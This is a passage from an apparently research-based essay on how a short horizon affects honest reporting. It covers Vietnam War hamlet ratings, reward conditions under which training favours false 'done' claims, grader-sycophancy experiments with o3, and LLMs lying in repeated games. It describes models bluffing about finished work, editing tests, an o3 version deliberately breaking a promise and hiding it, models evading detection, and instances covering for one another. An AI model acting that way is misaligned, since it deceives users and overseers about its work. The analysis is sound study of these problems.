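There are better figures from the Vietnam War on how ratings changed during a tour. From January 1967, the American adviser in each district had to rate every hamlet once a month for security and development, from A down to E. Pool, Fowler and colleagues interviewed 40 of these advisers and analysed their ratings for the US Army in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968).

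Half the advisers changed some of their predecessor's ratings in their first month. Among 16 provinces for which the study gives figures, ratings in that month rose on balance in 11 and fell in one. Most of the changes should have been downward if newcomers had been marking hamlets down so that they could show progress later.

Pool and colleagues concluded that advisers were not inflating their ratings and found no upward bias over the length of a tour. However, their data stop at the eighth month because the rating system was new. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2015), American military advisers in the early 1960s were limited to one-year tours without extensions. If that limit still applied in 1967, the study does not cover the last four months of a tour, when departure should have mattered most.

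Advisers may have started rating differently in their eighth month of service. Ratings rose on balance in seven of the 11 provinces with figures for that month, by 15% or more in four of them, and fell in none. But Pool and colleagues found no significant link between that month and changes in ratings. The advisers who had served that long had also all started at about the same time, so a real improvement in late summer 1967 would have produced the same rise.

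These advisers had little to gain from inflating their ratings. The officials who evaluated them said they didn't count rising or falling hamlet ratings for or against an adviser. Only one of the 40 advisers said his evaluator's likely reaction affected how he rated hamlets. The study therefore isn't evidence of what advisers would have done in their final months if their careers had depended on showing progress.

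It does show that honest errors can lean in one direction. The researchers made their own ratings in 28 districts. They agreed with the adviser in 20, and found the adviser too optimistic in seven and too pessimistic in one. This looks like inflation, but most of the optimism came from advisers who didn't speak Vietnamese:

| Advisers | Number | Rated too high |
|---|---|---|
| With Vietnamese language training | 16 | 1 |
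| Without it | 12 | 6 |
| Rating fewer than 40 hamlets | 10 | 0 |
| Rating 40 to 79 hamlets | 13 | 4 |
| Rating 80 or more hamlets | 5 | 3 |

Ignorance explains the difference between the first two rows better than deceit does, because an adviser doesn't need to speak Vietnamese to exaggerate. Advisers with too many hamlets to visit also seem to have erred towards optimism. Pool and colleagues found the same tendency in large hamlets and suggested that some government activity was nearly always visible there and drew the adviser's attention. An overworked reporter may similarly notice the work that has been done without noticing what is missing.

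Outside ratings of this kind, made just before and just after a handover, could show whether the departing commander was too generous or the new one too harsh. To test whether the departure date caused the difference, researchers would also need to compare commanders who left on schedule with those whose tours the Army unexpectedly extended.

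## What an AI agent's horizon is and what training rewards

A commander who hands over a district is still the same person in the next post, so it is clear who has left and what can still affect them. This is less clear with an AI agent, because several things could count as the author of its report, and some last much longer than others. In the payments case, customers noticed the wrong balances a week after the agent advised the company to ship. The table shows how that news could affect each possible author.

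| Candidate | When it ends | How the wrong balances could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Action, such as writing the report | Within seconds or minutes | They couldn't |
| Episode | After the last action that shares its reward | Only if the grader waits for them |
| Instance | When the session ends | Only if somebody reopens the session |
| Model | When the developer withdraws it | Through later training, saved notes or an early withdrawal |
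| Developer | Usually long after any one model | Through complaints, lost customers and lawsuits |

An episode exists only in training and doesn't have to match a session. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives the example of a model that does a task and then earns a separate reward for confessing how it cheated. The task and the confession are different episodes, even if the confession comes moments later. Several sessions can also share one reward.

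The instance most closely resembles an employee who has left. But its reporting habits came from the model's training on many earlier episodes, and they will also shape the report the next company gets. The model still exists when the balances turn out wrong, though the customers' losses don't change it unless the developer acts on them. Like a company that sends a new contractor to every job, the developer bears the losses and has a reputation to protect, but it doesn't write the reports. It influences them mainly through what it rewards in training.

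### Selection without calculation

Training can make false reports more common even if the model has no idea that it will be absent when the outcome arrives. Suppose a model has failed to finish a task. The grader gives a reward of 1 if it accepts "done", 0 if it catches a false "done", and *h* for an honest admission. If *q* is the chance of being caught, a false claim earns 1 − *q* on average, so training strengthens false claims whenever

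*q* < 1 − *h*.

The earlier reporting model gives the same condition for an agent that is certain to be gone, has no aversion to lying and loses only the reward if caught.

In a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm makes its behavior in above-average attempts more likely and its behavior in below-average attempts less likely. Suppose a false claim of completion earns 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if the grader catches it, while admitting failure earns 0.3. In eight failed attempts, the model claims completion four times and admits failure four times, and the grader catches one of the false claims. The average reward is (3 × 1 + 0 + 4 × 0.3) / 8, or 0.525. The three accepted claims are 0.475 above the average, the caught one is 0.525 below it, and each admission is 0.225 below it, so on balance training makes false claims more likely.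 If the grader had caught three of the four, the average would have been 0.275, and training would have slightly favored admissions. The two behaviors earn the same average reward when the grader catches 70% of false claims.

The grader fixed the reward before anyone could see the customers' balances, so the balances don't affect it. The model never calculates what a false claim is worth. A retiring executive's departure can influence her forecast only if she knows she is leaving, but the short horizon can influence the model without any such knowledge because it is built into the reward.

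*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on what reinforcement learning produces, uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A model that says out of habit that its work is complete may get a lot of reward without being a reward optimizer in this sense.

Training can strengthen a false claim only if the model makes it during training. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show that when a model chooses between two answers, the average push towards the higher-reward answer is proportional to *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of attempts that give that answer. If false claims earn the higher reward, the push towards them is about 25 times stronger when they make up half of the attempts than when they make up 1%. Likewise, training cannot strengthen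 admissions of failure if the model has completely stopped making them.

### How a grader can miss a false claim

Developers rarely publish their values of *q* and *h*, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given model's training satisfied the condition. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the training may satisfy it, because a grader might rate a report lower if the agent discloses partial coverage than if it claims complete coverage.

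They also describe how a model could learn to misreport without making any false claims in training. If the training tasks are easy, the model always finishes them, so "done" is always true. During training, a model that has learned to finish the work and then say so will behave exactly like one that has only learned to say so. Their behavior differs later, when a user asks for a tedious job such as reading 221 files. Stricter checking during training wouldn't help, because there would be no false claims to catch.

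A grader can also miss a false claim when the agent later completes the work. *EnvOpt* (2026), a paper on improving the tasks used to train agents, describes two attempts at delivering audio clips. In both, the agent tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. One agent apologised for the error, while the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later got permission and delivered them, and both received full reward because the grading program checked only the final state. Training on these two attempts would not have favoured the truthful reply over the false one.

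### Claims that a test cannot confirm

Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiments test a threshold much like the one above. If a model is asked whether a program is correct, and it answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm the answer. No test can confirm "correct", so that answer resembles a readiness claim. Bottman and Oblomkov wanted to know when training teaches a model to call buggy programs correct.

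Let *b* be the reward for an unchecked "correct", *r* the reward for a confirmed bug, and *p* the model's chance of finding a valid failing input when it tries. For a buggy program, the honest attempt earns a higher reward on average if *pr* is greater than *b*. One of their models, a small coding model, succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before this training, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*.

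They tried this in seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. In every run where *pr*/*b* started above 1, the model ended up giving the honest answer more than 20% of the time. In six of the seven combinations, they also found a starting ratio below 1 at which every run ended with the model giving the honest answer 20% of the time or less.

Runs that started just below the threshold sometimes recovered. In four logic-puzzle runs that started at a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest answers fell to between 6% and 48%, then rose to between 68% and 85%. Practice had raised the model's success rate from 77% to about 86%, which lifted the ratio above 1. When the reward was random, with the same average at the start, practice couldn't increase it, and honesty collapsed in every run that started below the threshold. The values in the simple condition can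 therefore change during training, and a model that gets better at a task may stop bluffing about its work.

Too large a reward for the honest answer led the models to reject more correct programs. When the ratio was 3, the two code models ended up calling only about half of the correct programs correct, compared with 80% and 74% before. Too large a reward for admitting unfinished work would likewise encourage an agent to report finished work as unfinished.

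One of the models that bluffed kept the information it needed to answer truthfully, so ignorance is a poor explanation for its false answers. Before the reward training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to this model's internal activity on the logic puzzles. After the collapse, the same classifier still ranked the two kinds of puzzle almost perfectly (0.92 to 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5). The scores had shifted, however, so the classifier's original cutoff misclassified most of the puzzles the model was bluffing about.

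The models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and the longest runs lasted only 200 training steps. A production grader also evaluates much more than one verdict. But the experiment shows that reward alone can produce false claims in models that had mostly answered honestly.

### When the reward ignores the report

Suppose instead that the grader checks every answer perfectly and rewards only success. After a failure, a false claim and an honest admission then both earn 0, so the simple condition predicts no push toward either. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied almost exactly this case. They first taught a small model to admit failure, then trained it to combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They repeated the training 20 times.

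The 20 versions became similarly good at the task, solving between 34% and 49% of problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In one test, ten copies continued training from the same halfway point, with only the random choices changed. By the end, one admitted 11% of its failures and another 88%.

Training also discouraged admissions in a less obvious way. An admission comes only at the end of a failed attempt, so whenever other attempts in the group succeed, the attempt containing the admission scores below the group's average. Training then discourages the admission along with the mistakes that led to it. Feng and colleagues found this effect in all 517 groups where it could arise.

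Admissions of failure fell only slightly on average, from 68% to 63%, and ten of the 20 versions admitted failure more often than the starting model. Selection alone should have produced a steady decline. Shielding the admissions from the pressure raised their rate by 19 percentage points in a pilot with three pairs of runs, but removing the pressure entirely didn't eliminate the variation between runs.

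When the reward scarcely depends on the report, the direction of the reward therefore poorly predicts how a particular model will report. Two models with the same training recipe and the same test scores could differ greatly in honesty, partly by chance. However, smaller experiments with two other model families found much less variation.

### Where an episode ends

Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two meanings of the word. The intuitive episode is the natural unit people often picture, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training lasts from January to July, that span may be far shorter than six months but can't be longer, because consequences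 that come after training can't have changed the model.

An agent's horizon can differ from what training rewards. Carlsmith describes an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 for itself and giving 10 to the next day's agent. If all the agents give, each one after the first gets 10 instead of 1. Training does not always lead agents to give, even though the same model is there every day. In a 2020 experiment by Krueger and others, simple agents trained with a basic version of the method behind most language-model training learned to take the 1. With Q-learning, another method, some agents learned to give almost 90% of the time, even though the method was supposed to ignore later days' rewards.

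Selection between whole models can also lengthen the span. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games, after which the developer keeps the one that did best in the last game. This would favour an agent that sacrificed early games to do better in the last one. Similarly, a developer that compared two versions of a model by counting complaints a month after each job would favour the version whose reports proved accurate, although this pressure may be much weaker than the reward on each task.

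Within an episode, many algorithms strengthen each action according to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose a false report earns 1 at once and a penalty of 2 arrives five steps later. If γ is 0.9, the return is 1 − 2 × 0.59, or about −0.18, and training discourages the report. If γ is 0.8, the return is about 0.34 and training encourages it. If the penalty arrives after the episode ends, it isn't included in the sum.

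When the only reward comes at the end of an episode and the discount factor γ is 1, every action in the episode has the same return. The agent in the payments case could earn a high score for a useful review despite its false claim. Training would then reinforce the false claim along with the good work.

None of this guarantees that the resulting model will have episodic myopia, meaning that it cares only about the current episode. *Open Problems with Myopia* says that short-sighted training might produce such a model but is not enough to ensure it. Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. It could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, not just in those ten minutes, because both goals may earn the same reward.

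### Models that pursue reward

So far the model has followed habits that earned reward. A more capable model might represent the reward, or something close to it, and choose actions to get it. Redwood Research calls models that pursue success in the selection process "fitness-seekers" and describes three idealised kinds. Each would treat the 46 unread files differently.

An agent that seeks *reward on the episode* would say whatever the grader was most likely to reward. If it expected the grader to read only the report, it would claim to have opened every file. If someone then offered a separate reward for an honest list of its shortcuts, it would have no reason to protect the first report and might admit that it had skipped 46 files. It would care about the wrong balances only if it believed the episode was still running when they appeared.

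An agent that seeks *return on the action* cares only about the rewards that follow its current step. If the only reward comes at the end, it behaves just like an agent that seeks reward on the episode. The two differ when the grader rewards steps separately. Suppose the agent has already earned credit for reading files, and the grader then rewards an accurate report. Revealing that the earlier steps were careless doesn't reduce the return on writing the report, even if the grader takes back the credit for those steps.

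A model that seeks *influence through deployment* has a much longer horizon. It wants to be the model that does the work after training ends, and will give up reward now to achieve that. If customers' complaints might lead the developer to withdraw the model, it has reason to admit that it left files unread. But if it thinks nobody will trace the fault back to the review, and that users prefer models that sound thorough, the same goal gives it reason to make the false claim. It is then in the same position as the officers who fudged reports because they wanted a long career.

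A model of this last kind could also be hard to detect. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated environment. A model that cares only about current reward should accept if it believes the offer, whereas a model that wants to stay in use has reason to refuse. But if developers keep removing the models they catch, they may end up selecting one that avoids detection.

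Redwood Research doesn't expect real models to fit these types neatly. It also excludes fixed habits from the category, so a model that has merely picked up the phrase "all files reviewed" isn't a fitness-seeker. This affects the test of telling an agent that someone will compare its report with the log, because the warning should change a fitness-seeker's report, but a model acting out of habit may write the same sentence as before.

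### Do models side with the grader?

A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader and one whose goal is to do what its developer intended will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues gave models false beliefs that made these goals conflict (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

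Researchers took four versions of OpenAI's 2025 model o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in computer code and a company leadership that prefers double ones. For another, the preferences were swapped. If both copies write code with the quotation marks their grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

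Højmark and colleagues repeated this with three matters of coding style. They set the grader against the leadership, users, and an invented European law, and also set those three against one another. They tested 36 copies of each version on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader, though the increase was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others. Preferences changed comparatively little in the pairings without a grader, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

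A second experiment is closer to status reporting. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but couldn't complete the task without it. This time the documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of the model | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
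|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so its behavior changed little when it learned that the grader favored completion but a great deal when it learned that the grader favored honesty. A similar difference appeared in a task where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report.

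In one example, the late version recalled that the leadership condemned broken promises, then reasoned that the grader ran tests and would fail unfinished work. It wrote, "This is explicit deception", made the promise, used the tool and didn't tell the user. Højmark and colleagues picked this example because it was striking, so it is weak evidence of how often models reason this way. But the model was reasoning about a score that would arrive at the end of the task, and in the published excerpt it doesn't consider whether it will still be around later.

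To check the method, they applied it to models whose aims they already knew something about. One was an open model that Redwood Research had given training that taught it to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Its preference for the grader's coding style rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it. In a second model with similar training, the preference rose only from 2 points to 15.

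The main result comes from a single training run of one model family, on mostly short tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed more than the intended belief, though this would explain the trend only if it affected late versions differently. The method doesn't reveal whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something later, such as avoiding changes to itself. The experiment therefore shows that a model's honesty can depend on what it thinks a grader wants, but not how far ahead the model is looking.

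### Honesty as a value

An agent that will be gone when outcomes arrive may still tell the truth because it values honesty. This doesn't require a long horizon, since a false report is already dishonest when the agent writes it. *Open Problems with Myopia* makes the general point that an agent can be short-sighted about many goals. An agent that cares only about the present could still care about telling the truth now.

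An agent could also care about the company's customers, much as a retiring engineer may care whether a bridge stands. It would then take their losses into account even though those losses could never affect it. Carlsmith's gold-coin example shows that such a concern could survive training on short episodes. But caring about the outcome doesn't always make an agent more honest. The captain who changed the recorded distance of a bomb blast was worried about what would happen to the platoon.

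A value like this matters only if it holds when honesty earns less reward. It mostly didn't hold in the late version of o3, although that version had received no safety training. The early version kept its promise 60% of the time even when it believed the grader rewarded completion. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, one model answered honestly 99% of the time before the reward training and almost never after the runs that rewarded bluffing most. A short-lived agent can thus have honest habits, but training that rewards false claims can remove them.

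### Reasoning about copies

An agent might also be honest for the sake of other instances, or because it expects them to reason as it does. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 from the agent in the next episode. Even an agent that cares only about its own episode may have reason not to press the button if its predecessor thought in the same way. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which leaves it down 9 points overall, whereas if it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, which leaves it at 0.

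Pressing the button is like making a false report that pleases one user but makes the next less willing to believe the model. Every instance would be better off if they all told the truth.

The argument doesn't require exact copies. Let *d* be how much more likely the predecessor is to have pressed if this agent presses than if it refrains. Refraining looks better when 10*d* is greater than 1, which means a difference of more than ten percentage points. The dispute is over whether *d* should count at all, since this agent can't change what the predecessor has already done. Someone who counts only the effects of their own choice will press the button however similar the two agents are.

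Training that rewards each episode separately favours pressing. An agent that refrains loses a point in its own episode, and the points it saves count towards a different episode. The simple agents in the Krueger experiment learned to take the point in a similar situation. A comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* makes the same argument about models that seek reward, but notes that selection between whole models could encourage them to help one another. Training may exert little pressure, though, if its episodes never affect each other.

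Even if instances did cooperate, users wouldn't necessarily get honest reports. Suppose a company asks a second instance of the same model to check the first one's work. An instance that cared about its copies might let a false claim pass so that users keep trusting the model. In this arrangement, a short horizon is better for the user. Redwood Research argues that a checker that cares only about reward on its own episode has no motive to cover for another instance, because it gains nothing by doing so and risks a low score.

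### Doubt about being in training

An agent may not know whether it is doing real work or being trained. Suppose a false report gains it 1 in real use, where nobody checks, and loses it 10 in training, where the grader reads the log, while an honest report gets 0 in both. The agent then does better to tell the truth if it thinks the chance that it is in training is more than one in eleven, or about 9%. An agent whose session really is about to end may therefore still report honestly, because it thinks it could be in training.

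At least some models consider the possibility of a grader. Højmark and colleagues designed tests to elicit this, and the o3 versions mentioned graders in about 30% of their written reasoning. The researchers also cite an Anthropic finding that signs of grader awareness appeared inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including ones where neither the task nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

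But this kind of doubt encourages honesty only if the agent expects the grader to reward honesty. An agent trained by graders who read only the final report would have learned that a confident "done" scores well. If it suspected that it was back in training, it would have another reason to report the task as done.

Some agents might not respond to evidence that training is over. Redwood Research distinguishes a model that always acts as if it were in training from one that acts on its own estimate of the chance that it is. The first kind should write the same report even if a user tells it that nobody will grade or check it. The second kind would pursue reward less, and its other motives would matter more. If it had some concern for the user, its last report could be more honest than the ones it wrote for a grader.

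## Language models in games with a known last round

A repeated game can show whether a language model behaves differently when nobody can respond to its next move. The researcher states the number of rounds in the prompt, then compares the model's move in the last round with its move in the round before. A model that ignores the end should play both rounds similarly.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The last-round results come from the ten-round cooperation games, mainly versions of the prisoner's dilemma and games in which players contribute to a shared pot. The standard prisoner's dilemma used the same payoffs as the two contractors' game (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). The prompt gave the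 current round and the total number of rounds, and labeled the options with neutral letters such as J and F.

The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
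| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Affonso describes three patterns of cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates less as the game goes on, but with no sudden drop at the end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperates more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds, then defects in the tenth and last round of all 61 games. GPT-4.1 collapses in much the same way. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperates. Some models fall between these patterns, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which loses about half of its cooperation in the last round.

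The 57% for Claude Opus 4.6 probably depends on how its opponents played. The most capable models, including all those in the table except GPT-5 Nano, played only against fixed programs, some of which always defect. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and under 5% of the time after its opponent had defected, so most of its defections in round ten were probably retaliation rather than a response to the game ending.

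For the same reason, the 57% is hard to compare with human results. Affonso compares it with 10 to 20% for people in a last round, and the figure in the New York experiment was lower still. But those people were playing other people, most of whom had already stopped cooperating, while many of the programs the model played would have kept cooperating as long as it did. The change from round nine to round ten is a better measure of the effect of the approaching end.

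A player with the standard payoffs who faces a tit-for-tat program earns 30 points by always cooperating, 32 by defecting only in round ten, and 14 by always defecting. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is thus the best possible reply to tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano's pattern is what backward induction recommends against a rational opponent, but against tit-for-tat it earns less than half of the maximum.

Affonso likens Gemini 3 Pro to the players in the theory of Kreps and colleagues, who build a reputation and then exploit it. This fits what Gemini 3 models wrote while deciding. They often mentioned trust and reputation through round nine, then switched to words such as "defect". But a much simpler rule would produce the same moves, which is to cooperate with anyone who cooperates and defect when the round number equals the total. Gemini 3 Pro also differed from human players, who learned over many games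 to defect a round earlier than their opponents. It cooperated as often in round nine as in round eight, and it had no earlier games to learn from because each game started from a fresh prompt.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may cooperate to the end because they value cooperation for its own sake. They cite fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning even in the last round. But Affonso concedes that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

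### Size or training?

Smaller models can react to being told that a game is finite without reacting to its last round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Four copies of a model played ten rounds together. In each round, every player got 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players for every token put in. The giver therefore lost 0.6 on each token, while the other three gained 1.2 between them. If everyone gave everything, each player would earn 32 per round, compared with 20 if nobody gave anything.

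In the human data that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size.

Teo then varied the game length stated in the prompt. One version announced ten rounds, and another gave an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The instruction-trained version of the largest model gave between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens in the open-ended game than in the ten-round game. Smaller models showed no such difference, and neither did the 32-billion-parameter model before instruction training.

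The large model's response is in the direction that theory implies. A player earns 32 if everyone gives everything, 20 if no one gives, and 44 by keeping everything while the others give everything. By the grim-trigger formula, players can sustain full giving if the chance of another round is at least (44 − 32)/(44 − 20), or one half, and here it was 80%. They can't sustain it when the last round is known. The model wasn't just responding to a longer game, because the open-ended version would last only five rounds on average.

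Yet when the prompt added "This is the final round", the same model still gave its usual amount at all but one setting of the randomness in its answers. Teo treats that exception as noise and concludes that the model has learned to associate fixed-length games with less cooperation but doesn't work out what follows from being in the last round.

This part of the test may be flawed. In the prompt that Teo prints, the announcement of the final round comes after a history of only two rounds, though the task is supposed to last ten. If the real prompts looked like this, the model had some reason to disregard the announcement.

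Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in larger models, which could explain why cooperation collapses in the last round with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 but not with Qwen 2.5. Size may be necessary, but it can't be enough, because Claude Opus 4.6 is also far more capable than the Qwen models and shows no drop. Sonnet 4.5 cooperates much less in round ten and Sonnet 4.6 doesn't, probably because of differences in training, since both come from the same developer and occupy the same place in its range. Training also mattered in Teo's experiment, where the large model distinguished between the two kinds of game only after instruction training.

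The amount of reasoning may matter too. Teo prompted models for only a number, whereas Affonso's models wrote some text while deciding. A model that writes "this is round ten of ten" before choosing is more likely to act on it.

The shared-pot game itself is a less likely explanation. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had models play a three-player version that they knew would last ten rounds, as well as a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The researchers report a shift towards defection at the end. Running the Qwen models in Affonso's games, with and without room to reason, would help separate these explanations.

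### When the players don't know the end

An experiment can have a fixed last round and still provide no evidence about backward induction. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their March 2026 study of seven models. The study included a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players could exchange messages. The first version described the game as having a known maximum length and compared the models' cooperation with the prediction of backward induction.

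Pechon-Elkins and Chun checked their records and found that every game had lasted 15 rounds and that the prompts gave only the current round number. They withdrew the comparison because backward induction applies only to players who know which round is last.

A recording error had created a false decline in cooperation. Each answer had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and the model Kimi K2 Thinking often used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software recorded each empty answer as a defection, which happened in 1,498 of the model's 1,920 moves. In the original records, cooperation across all models fell to 76%. Without the empty answers, it was about 95% in the first two rounds and 90% in the last five.

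An error like this could easily look like a last-round effect, because the history in the prompt grows with every round, so a model may need more reasoning and run out of space more often towards the end. But it doesn't explain Gemini 3 Pro's collapse, because Affonso excluded answers that the software couldn't read, and these made up less than 1% of the total.

### Announcing one thing and doing another

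The agents in the games described so far make no reports. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to reporting in *When Agents Lie* by having models announce what they would do. Groups of five played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then chose its action in private. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

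In one of the games, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person who eats it and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. If all five order the cheap dish, each gains $3. If all five order the expensive dish, each gains $2. But if only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner gains $6.80, because the others pay for most of it.

When all five agents were copies of GPT-5.2, they broke 97% of their announcements in this game, and they had nearly always stated in their private plans that they would. Claude Opus 4.6 broke 27%. In a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort any agent made, GPT-5.2 broke 15% and Claude Opus 4.6 broke none, so a model's honesty in one game is a poor guide to its honesty in another.

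Breaking an announcement isn't always selfish. Copies of Llama 4 Maverick broke 98% of their announcements at the restaurant by saying they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Each copy gained almost the full $3.

Shi and colleagues publish the share of broken announcements in every round. The table gives some examples.

| Game and model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
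|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant, GPT-5.2 | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Restaurant, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 28% | 21% |
| Shared pot, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 1% | 5% |
| Shared pot, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 10% | 8% |
| Shared pot, Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 91% | 90% |
| Volunteering, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 33% | 33% |

Like the 15-round experiment, this one can't test for a last-round effect. The prompts that Shi and colleagues print don't include the number of rounds, so the agents apparently had no way of knowing that round ten was the last. Lying didn't surge in that round. Across all 18 combinations of game and model, the share of broken announcements rose between rounds nine and ten in four, by at most four percentage points, fell in twelve, and stayed the same in two.

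It does show how announcements change when others can see whether they were true. In restaurant groups that mixed Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2, both models ordered the expensive dish in every round. At first they falsely announced the cheap one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish truthfully and trusted each other more. They became more honest without cooperating more, perhaps because a false promise gains nothing once nobody believes it.

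Believing such promises could be costly. A Llama agent playing with four Claude agents tended to order cheaply when the others said they would. When it announced first, it gained an average of 2 cents a round, while each Claude agent gained $2.62.

### When others remember who told the truth

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) used a longer game to test what happens when agents can see one another's records. Twenty GPT-5 mini agents built up industry and armies for up to 40 turns while using up a shared natural resource. If it ran out, everyone lost. Each agent could declare whether it would attack on the next turn, and whom. The researchers counted a declaration as a lie if the agent then did something else.

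By this measure, 44% of declarations were lies even when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% when it permitted lying. In most of these lies, the agent either didn't carry out a threat or attacked a different target from the one it had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4 to 2% of declarations.

The 44% figure probably overstates deception, because agents declared an intention on one turn and acted on the next. If the target had built a larger army in the meantime, an agent that sensibly called off its attack would count as a liar. Shi and colleagues collected private plans, which help distinguish a change of mind from planned deception, but this game had nothing equivalent.

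In some runs, each agent also saw a summary of how truthful its neighbours had been. The summaries left the overall share of lies about the same, but agents attacked less often after promising peace. The summaries also seemed to help the group. When the prompt didn't permit lying, the share of the resource left at the end was 54% with the summaries, up from 40% without them.

The pattern looks a little like that in Tergiman and Villeval's experiment, where people with a fixed partner gave up mainly the lies that were likely to be exposed. In the language models' games, every mismatch between word and deed was visible afterwards, so the chance of exposure doesn't explain why the agents gave up one kind of lie more than the rest. Breaking a promise of peace harms the victim more than making an empty threat does, and agents may have expected stronger retaliation for it. Bhandary and colleagues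 don't break down lies by turn, so it's unclear whether they became more common towards the end.

### From a payoff table to a work report

A model may defect in round ten because it recognises a textbook problem. Many courses teach the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs and the same solution, and renaming the options J and F barely disguises it. A model that treats the prompt as an exam question will give the answer it has learned, even if it would act differently with a real user. Affonso planned to present the games with different cover stories, which might have tested this, but didn't run those versions on a large scale.

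The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model bluffs. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also had models play a bluffing game, in which a player with a low number could claim a higher one and the opponent could challenge the claim. GPT-4o-mini bluffed with 8% of its low numbers when the prompt presented the game as a story, 67% when it described the same rules formally, and 65% when it gave only the payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed with about 59% in all three versions. The prompts also differed in other ways, such as how clearly they displayed the claims a player could make, so the story may not be what lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate. Whatever the cause, a rate that can change eightfold when the prompt is rewritten is weak evidence of how often the model would mislead a user.

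Some prompts also tell the model to be selfish. Shi and colleagues instructed the agent to "make a strategic decision to maximize your outcome", so an agent that broke its word to earn more was partly following instructions. A user who asks for a review of a payments service gives no such instruction, and the agent sees no table showing what it would gain by claiming to have read every file.

The timing also differs. In the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players move at once and the game ends. After an agent submits a status report, the user can still check the log, ask a question or refuse the work. The last round more closely resembles a report that nobody will check until the agent has gone.

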